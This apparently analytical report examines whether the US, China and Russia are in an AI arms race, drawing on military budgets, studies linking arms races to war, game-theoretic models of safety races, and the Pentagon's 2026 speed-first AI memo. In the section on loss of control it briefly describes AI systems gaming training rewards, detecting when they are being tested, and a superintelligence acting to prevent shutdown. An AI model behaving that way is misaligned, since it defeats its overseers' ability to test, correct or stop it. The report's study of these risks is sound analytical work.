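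*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues in detail for speeding up. A weapon with people inside has to be large, fairly slow and able to return home, but an uncrewed one can be small, cheap and disposable. Ferguson argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of such weapons a day, and that only automated defences could stop an attack by 10,000 of them. Military power would then depend on drone factories, AI, training data from real combat, and organisations willing to change. He writes that China dominates drone manufacturing and is close to the United States in AI, but lacks data from recent combat.

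Ferguson thinks a superpower will need to invest on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. He rejects treaties as an alternative because states can easily hide software and training data, so a government that complied could not tell whether its rivals had too.

Much of his evidence is about slow institutions rather than a rival's build-up. He blames American procurement for the outcome of the Iran war, and he says Ukraine, which is not a great power, has the world's most sophisticated drone forces. This is better evidence for reforming the Pentagon than for the idea that China and the United States are driving each other's purchases.

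### Those who say the term does not fit

Scharre, who had earlier worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, accepted that the United States and China were rivals of comparable strength, but he thought that their spending on military AI did not fit the term "arms race". Bloomberg Government estimated that the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", and he warned that the competition could be dangerous without being an arms race.

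His other objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, a point that recalls Horowitz's comparison with electricity. Early industrialisers gained power mainly because their whole economies grew. Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by only 7 per cent. If AI works the same way, the most valuable gains will come from factories, offices and hospitals.

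Chinese planners often describe AI as a general-purpose technology. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. However, a general-purpose technology can still be part of an arms race. Britain and Germany raced to build steam-powered battleships, even though steam also had peaceful uses. AI as a whole can't be treated as an arms race because it is general-purpose, but drones and targeting systems have to be judged separately.

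### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by making governments less willing to cooperate or persuading them to start one. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies spread the idea of a race. The Transformer article summarises its findings.

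Many of the people who promoted the idea of an arms race had a commercial interest in it. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One official later decided that Altman's warning was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies have used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation.

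A claim can be true even if people profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of those who make this one are sincere. It has much better evidence that the idea changed American policy than that it changed Chinese policy. For China, it relies largely on what researchers heard from Chinese colleagues. One participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the American plan made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

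False beliefs can contribute to a real build-up. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its forces before satellite photographs showed that the "missile gap" was in America's favor. AI capability is even harder to measure than missile numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that two governments could reach quite different conclusions about which of them is ahead.

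### What Chinese and Russian officials say

Chinese officials describe their military spending as restrained and blame the United States for the competition. In March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, a military spokesman, called the increases "steady and reasonable" and said the government matched them to economic growth, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The state-run newspaper China Daily reported that a large part of the 2026 American military budget would go to efforts aimed at China. In a 2021 paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations meeting, China urged states not to use the technology to seek absolute military advantage.

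These statements are hard to reconcile with Xi Jinping's call for faster work on uncrewed, intelligent forces. A government can deny taking part in an arms race while preparing to win one, and American officials have just as strong an incentive to exaggerate the race.

Russian leaders want access to the technology but fear the cost of competing. Vladimir Putin seemed to call for a race in 2017, when he said that the leader in AI would rule the world. But in his annual address of February 2024, he accused the West of trying to drag Russia into an arms race that would exhaust it. He said the same had happened to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. By the time of the address, Russia was already spending heavily on its war in Ukraine.

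### What the budgets show

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates of military spending. The table shows its estimates for 2025, taken from SIPRI (2026).

| | Military spending in 2025 | Change from 2024, after inflation | Public figures for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | down 7.5 per cent | Several, which depend on what counts as AI |
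| China | about $336 billion | up 7.4 per cent | No overall figure |
| Russia | about $190 billion | up 5.9 per cent | No overall figure |

None of the three reached Wallace's 10 per cent. The American figure fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year, after approving $127 billion over the previous three years. Nan Tian of SIPRI expected the fall to be short-lived because Congress had already approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to the Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

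China's official defence budget has risen steadily. It grew by 7.2 per cent in each of the three years to 2025 and by 7 per cent in 2026, to 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion (Defense News, *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%*, 2026). China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* reports that growth has stayed in single digits every year since 2016. If Chinese leaders were responding strongly to American talk of a race, the budget might have jumped as that talk increased, but it did not. However, a budget that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years, so a steady build-up can change the balance of power without meeting Wallace's test.

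Outside estimates of China's military spending are higher than the official total. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares an official budget of about $246.5 billion for 2025 with estimates of $335.5 billion from SIPRI and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London. The Strategist's *Despite a supposedly defensive policy, China’s military budget rises fast* attributes part of the gap to military research that the armed forces do not pay for.

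The missing research money matters particularly for AI, because a Chinese university or company may develop software that the army later uses without the spending appearing in any military budget. Georgetown's study of procurement notices shows that the army buys a great deal of AI, but it cannot show whether purchases are growing faster than before or how much they cost in total. For the same reason, nobody can check Wang's claim that China spends three times as much as the United States.

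Russia's total military spending is also a poor measure of whether it is racing the United States or China. SIPRI puts that spending at 7.5 per cent of economic output, a very heavy burden, and had estimated growth of 38 per cent for 2024. That growth easily exceeds Wallace's threshold, but the money went chiefly on the war with Ukraine rather than on matching the other two countries. Much of the Russian budget is secret, and nobody outside the government knows what share goes to AI.

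### The American request for 2027

American military AI spending may soon be too large for Scharre's argument to hold. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for AI data centres and computing equipment, and $2.4 billion for a secret programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence".

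The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from the Replicator drone programme, rose even more steeply. DroneXL (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million in 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

The $102.5 billion is about 7 per cent of the department's $1.45 trillion request, or ten times the share that Scharre cited. This comparison makes the case for an arms race look stronger than it is, because the newer figure covers far more than AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, but only $4.5 billion for the software that lets autonomous systems work together. Without the drone programme, the share falls to 3.4 per cent. The department also described that programme as a multi-year investment, so one year's spending would be lower.

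Growth rates are also misleading when a programme starts small. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024. That growth of about 31 per cent a year is well above Wallace's threshold, but the 2024 request was still only about 0.2 per cent of military spending. Almost any successful new technology would pass such a test in its early years. The result also depends heavily on whose definition of AI is used, since the $800 million is less than a sixth of Bloomberg Government's estimate for the year before.

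Congress has not approved the $102.5 billion. All of it belongs to a one-time package of $350 billion, which the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Chris Coons, a leading Democrat on defence spending, said Congress was out of time, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. He expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion, which would mean little growth over 2026, if any.

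The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed much less for the drone group than the administration requested. Its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, proposes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group. That $3 billion would still be 13 times what the group received in 2026. Although the request is good evidence of the administration's ambitions, the Senate's bill is a better guide to what it may be able to buy.

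The motives behind the American budget are mixed. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee justified its spending by citing the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also wanted to rebuild stocks of munitions, which recent operations had shown to be too small. The largest part of the administration's one-time package, $113 billion, would go to the defence industry, partly to bring manufacturing back to the United States. Wallace would not have counted growth driven by domestic industrial policy as part of an arms race.

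### Three pairs of states

The United States and China come closest to an arms race. They are rivals of comparable strength, and some of their programmes are open responses to each other, as Replicator was to China's greater numbers. But in 2025 their total spending moved in opposite directions, and China's has grown at almost the same rate for years. They are in a sustained military competition that could become an arms race, particularly if Congress funds something like the 2027 request and China responds.

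The United States and Russia still react to each other's nuclear forces, but in AI they are too unequal to meet Wallace's condition of comparable strength. Ferguson writes that Russia lags badly in everything from chips to advanced models, and that about a million people, many of them highly educated, left within months of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's main opponent in drone warfare is Ukraine. Each side quickly responds to the other's jamming, guidance and tactics, and Ferguson reports that product cycles now last only weeks. This is much closer to Richardson's picture of mutual reaction than anything between Russia and the United States, although scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for states at peace.

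On the public evidence, China and Russia are not racing each other. Chinese factories supply parts for Russian drones, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. They also judge it likely that smaller wars will speed up the great powers' military competition in AI, because such wars show which weapons work and spread knowledge of them. The American copy of an Iranian drone fits this pattern. The great powers often react to other countries' wars, and a model of only two or three states leaves this out.

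### Weapons, chips and general models

The answer for the United States and China also differs from one technology to another.

| Technology | Growth | Evidence that each reacts to the other | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and autonomous weapons | Rapid in American plans; unknown in China | Some, though Ukraine matters as much | Possibly the start of an arms race |
| Targeting and decision-support software | Rapid in American use; hard to measure in China | Both want to decide faster than the other | Competition, but too little data to call it a race |
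| Advanced chips | Very rapid, mostly for civilian customers | Strong | An economic contest with military aims |
| General AI models | Very rapid, mostly with private money | Strong between companies, weaker between governments | A technology race |
| Biotechnology | Rapid in civilian industry | Suspicion and calls for more spending | No known race in weapons |
| Nanotechnology | No separate military build-up | Little | No race |

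Chips are the clearest case of action and reaction between the United States and China. The Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect". It expects Washington to adopt harsher measures to protect its lead, and China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that the American approach could provoke a conflict and damage efforts to agree on AI safety. Each government restricts exports to limit what the other can build later, although the restrictions themselves produce no weapons.

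Private companies pay for most of the contest to build the most capable general models, and American developers compete with one another at least as intensely as with Chinese ones. Winning could bring more customers, faster scientific research or, according to those who expect AI far beyond human ability, lasting dominance over every other state. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

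The Chinese government is probably not running the same race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Transformer points out that the government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project, which a serious state effort would probably need. Several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. One of them, Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

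Plans can change quickly, and a state can keep its most important programme out of them. China's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that officials now see the largest models as strategic assets. They may hold this view without expecting one country to win everything, since governments also protect technologies that they regard as ordinary sources of wealth.

The two contests overlap because armed forces buy general models and the computers that run them. The Department of War now depends heavily on companies for data centres, but the $46 billion it requested for AI infrastructure would give it some of its own. If general models came to determine how well weapons work, a lead in one contest would bring a lead in the other. Wallace's test would then miss much of the race, because most of the spending would appear in company accounts.

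### Whether arms races have led to war

Wallace's 1979 study, *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars. Only 3 of the 71 disputes without an arms race became wars. A dispute was therefore about twenty times more likely to end in war if the two states had been in an arms race.

Critics soon found problems with the method. Wallace had divided the two world wars into pairs of opponents, so he counted Germany's wars with France and Russia in 1914 as separate results, although they came from the same crisis. His index of arms races also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so a very fast build-up by one could count as a race even if the other barely responded. Because he began with disputes, he could not say how many arms races had ended without one.

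The near-certainty in Wallace's figures came largely from how he counted. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983, he combined linked disputes and required both states to have built up their forces. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars in Diehl's sample began without such a build-up.

Despite the criticism, later studies still found some connection between arms races and war. Susan Sample compared the competing measures in 1997 and again found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, though the link looked weaker in the nuclear age. Researchers then paid more attention to whether the states were already rivals, with a history of disputes and an expectation of more. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) found that arms races between such rivals raised the risk of both disputes and war.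 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) found that arms races raised the risk of war mainly in long-standing rivalries and had little effect on it elsewhere.

These studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, because governments that expect a war buy weapons for it. A long quarrel may produce both the arms race and the war. If so, an agreement to limit weapons would do less to prevent war than settling the quarrel, though it might still save money and reduce fear.

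The United States and China, with their serious dispute over Taiwan, have the kind of rivalry that these researchers found most dangerous. The statistics are a much weaker guide to how large that danger is today, because great powers have fought each other directly in only one large war since 1945. Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, before China had nuclear weapons.

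## Why competitors might spend less on safety: the formal models

Rivalry could cause a catastrophe without a war if developers skimped on testing to finish first. Economists and political scientists study this possibility with formal models, simplified games in which each player chooses what serves it best, given what the others do. The players decide how much caution to give up for speed, whereas states in Richardson's older equations decide only how heavily to arm. The models help identify the conditions in which a competitor would gain from being careless, but they are not evidence that real governments behave this way.

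### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

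A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, while a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by going below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

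(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it, as a special case of a more general model.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.2 it can expect by letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Both teams know these odds exactly and neither wants a disaster, but the leader accepts the danger because it would lose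 if it were more careful.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues next drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more and teams gain relatively little by dropping precautions. They compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. The last case is plausible because a laboratory can know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is.

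Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. In this example, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Reducing enmity either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. When two teams have full information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

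Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. The paper concludes that more information means more danger, but its model contains an exception. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, a race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

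### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and measure decisiveness with a number, m. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 88 per cent if m is 10 and 98 per cent if m is 20. States have little reason to sacrifice safety for a lead that barely improves their chances, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

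Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer because a weak state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. They suggest openness in the early years of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy in the final stage. But to follow this advice, a government would have to know which stage it was in, and m is very hard to measure in a real race.

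The historical cases do not test the model closely. One is the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The scare sped up American production, but the model is about safety, and the scare is not evidence that American engineers tested their missiles less thoroughly.

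Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. A government that fears disasters less also makes its rival less careful, because the rival has to keep up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

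An advance in safety makes each use of the powerful version less dangerous, but it can also lead states to use that version when they would otherwise have held back. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Reducing the risk per use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would then help, because both states would already be using the powerful version. Safety research is also more likely to help when the states are bitter enemies, because they would use the powerful version anyway.

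Stafford and colleagues' other main result conflicts with the formula D/e, which implies that a closer race is more dangerous. They found that a trailing state may gamble on a technology it poorly understands if enmity is high and the gamble has a fair chance of success. As it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. But if enmity is moderate or the trailing state is very weak, it waits, and the danger grows as it catches up. Staying far ahead of a rival could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the level of enmity and how capable the rival is.

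### Whether a greater danger brings more caution

Newer models differ on whether players become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they do not, because the catastrophe appears in the same form in every player's payoff and so cancels out when each player decides whether to wait. A state that expects to suffer equally whether it or its rival builds the dangerous system gains no safety by letting the rival go first.

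*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Greater danger slows the firms because the leader can lower its own risk by pausing.

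Suppose safety research can advance half as fast as the firms could, and their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced. If they slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. Racing would therefore leave both worse off if it carried an effective risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year. They might still race, since each may doubt that the other will slow down.

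In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found secrecy safer in many cases because their teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh studied companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

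Game theorists describe the same disagreement as a choice between two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats military competition this way, assuming that states care more about relative power than about safety, and concludes that rivals will cut alignment work to the minimum. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained, so the problem is mainly how to reassure each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause, without assuming either game, and works out how damaging the race must be before a pause serves their own interests.

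In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect of competition among three AI companies. In his main example, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent because safety researchers would have more time.

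The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other inputs to make competing companies race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

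### A single prize and a shared disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins everything. This might be true of superintelligence if it arrived suddenly and let its owner disarm everyone else, but it describes most military AI in 2026 poorly. Russian and Ukrainian drone makers change their designs within weeks, so a side that falls behind can soon recover. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting even between bitter rivals developing a new fighter jet or tank, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner. Enmity, as both papers use the term, therefore depends on the stakes as well as on hatred, so two states that loathe each other can still have a low e for a particular weapon.

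The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone. A nuclear war would, and an engineered disease might, but a drone that attacks its own side's trucks mainly harms the army that launched it. Such losses give an army more reason to be careful, though perhaps not enough. When Stafford and colleagues changed their model so that a disaster hurt only the state that deployed the technology, competition still led both states to take greater risks than they would have taken alone. They mention the United States in the Second World War, which moved rapidly from biplanes to jets while aviation accidents at home killed more than 15,000 people. Competition was not the only cause of those deaths, since the country was also training huge numbers of inexperienced crews.

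### Unreliable weapons lose battles

The assumption that safety always slows a competitor down is the most doubtful one for armed forces. Some of the testing that makes a weapon safer also makes its owner more likely to win, because the weapon becomes less likely to jam, miss or attack its own side. Stafford and colleagues allow for part of this, since a state in their model can deploy a new weapon and find that a design flaw makes it useless in combat.

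A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose better reliability recovers half of the performance a team loses to safety precautions. A team's score is then its capability minus half its safety level, and the leader chooses a safety level of 2D/e instead of D/e. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If reliability recovered all of the lost performance, every team would choose complete safety.

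This argument is strongest for frequently used weapons whose failures are obvious, because crews complain and commanders stop ordering models that do not work. It is weaker for systems that sit unused for years, such as software that warns of a nuclear attack, because a fault may stay hidden until a crisis. Reliability is only one part of safety. A missile that always hits its target can still start a war if the other side misreads the launch, and a cyberweapon that works perfectly can still end up with criminals, as some American ones have. Armies therefore have good reasons of their own to test whether a weapon works, but weaker reasons to study its effects on civilians, neutral countries or a nervous opponent.

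### States as single decision-makers

Each state in these models is a single player with a single set of preferences. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that in real governments, military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders judge the same uncertainties differently. A contractor may profit from haste and bear few of the consequences of an accident, while a test office may have the power to delay a weapon. Internal divisions can therefore make a state more or less careful than the models imply. Because private companies build the strongest AI systems, American companies could keep racing one another even if the United States stopped racing China.

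The players in these models also know the true risks, whereas real developers disagree about them. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone. If three developers cared nothing about winning but each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would still be a 27 per cent chance that at least one would make this mistake.

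### Loss of control and the case for winning anyway

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would carry three risks. As in earlier arms races, a country might lose, or the race might lead to war. The third risk, which is new, is that people would lose control of the AI, and then even the country that finished first would not have won.

Their case rests on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Developers train systems with rewards that only roughly represent what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may behave differently once it is in use. The strongest current models can often detect when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm people without hating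 them, simply by taking resources they need. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

A race would leave less time to solve these problems and would draw money and researchers away from them. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety and for the public to debate the risks. All this is plausible, but people still disagree about how likely a superintelligent system is to have harmful goals, and nobody has built one.

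Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such officials would have an enmity close to 1, or even above it. The 2013 model does not cover values above 1.

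People who think that losing would be worse have a serious reply, which is that a large lead gives the leader time to get safety right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for this reason. He said it could use up part of its lead by slowing down for extra alignment work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The formula D/e supports the first part of this argument, since a larger lead allows more safety. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.5 can choose complete safety.

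The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026) reports a similar view from a debate between two teams of Harvard students. The team defending current American policy argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other team replied that speed alone does not make a country secure.

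Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it. Washington would then have to persuade or force China to accept its terms without unacceptable losses. American leaders would have to use their lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power in the United States.

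These objections do not show that it would be safe for the United States to slow down alone. Suppose that the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, committed to complete safety. The laggard would then win with a safety level of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to about 20 per cent. The leader would expect a payoff of 0.4, the same as from racing. At an enmity of 0.9, however, it would expect only 0.08 from committing to complete safety and 0.22 from racing, although racing would carry a 78 per cent chance of disaster. People who agree about the dangers can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be.

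## Whether competition has reduced caution in practice

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, sent senior commanders and officials an AI strategy in which he made nearly the same trade-off as the teams in the formal models. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins", and he told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment. He might have meant agreement among offices, but the technical sense is more likely in a document about AI models.

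Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to deliver the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

He also wanted to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that also mentions testing, certification, contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that he counted testing rules among the blockers, although it could also mean that he wanted to remove obstacles to testing.

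Officials must report monthly on how quickly the main projects deploy their systems, and the AI office ranks other projects by "speed and impact". Hegseth also asked for figures on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions, but not for figures on errors or accidents. A manager whose budget depends on such figures has a reason to deploy early. The usage figures may weaken this incentive a little, since people tend to abandon software that does not work.

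The memorandum is strong evidence that a senior official used competition to justify accepting more risk, but it is less clear which competition he meant. The published text refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but doesn't mention China or Russia, and it attributes the pace of the race to commercial innovation in the US private sector.

### The argument for speed

Delay can be dangerous too. Newer models usually make fewer mistakes, so an army that spends two years certifying a model may end up with one that is less safe than its replacement. Hegseth made a similar point, writing that the models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". He also wanted troops to try new systems and report faults within days, because soldiers find problems that testers don't anticipate. Russian and Ukrainian drone makers already work this way.

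Some of the barriers also seem to protect nobody. One American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much as four hours on government systems did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued more broadly for haste, saying in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

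These arguments work best for office software, because a person can correct a bad summary before it does any harm. They are much weaker for weapons, where a rare fault can kill people and testers need many trials to find it. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. If a new model arrived every 30 days, they would have to run 100 trials a day and then repeat much of the work for the next version. They could run that many simulations overnight, but they could not fire that many missiles, and a simulation covers only the conditions its designers included.

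There is also a tension in Hegseth's plan. He wanted the Pentagon to be able to replace parts of its equipment as fast as companies replace their products, but a force that can update that quickly would also catch up quickly after spending an extra month on tests. In the formal models' terms, such a race is not very decisive, so a country gains little by giving up safety.

Practice has also lagged behind the orders. The Pentagon did not add ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its website for staff, until the end of August, almost eight months after the memorandum. So far, the memorandum is better evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want than of how much testing they have skipped.

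### Fewer testers and changing rules

The Pentagon had already cut back independent oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and give up its contractors. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run most tests, while the office approves the test plans, checks the results and reports to Congress. The office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024.

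The cut therefore mainly reduced the number of people who check the services' testing, and the services can still run as many trials as before. But a service that wants a new weapon has less reason to look for faults if nobody outside the service is likely to notice them.

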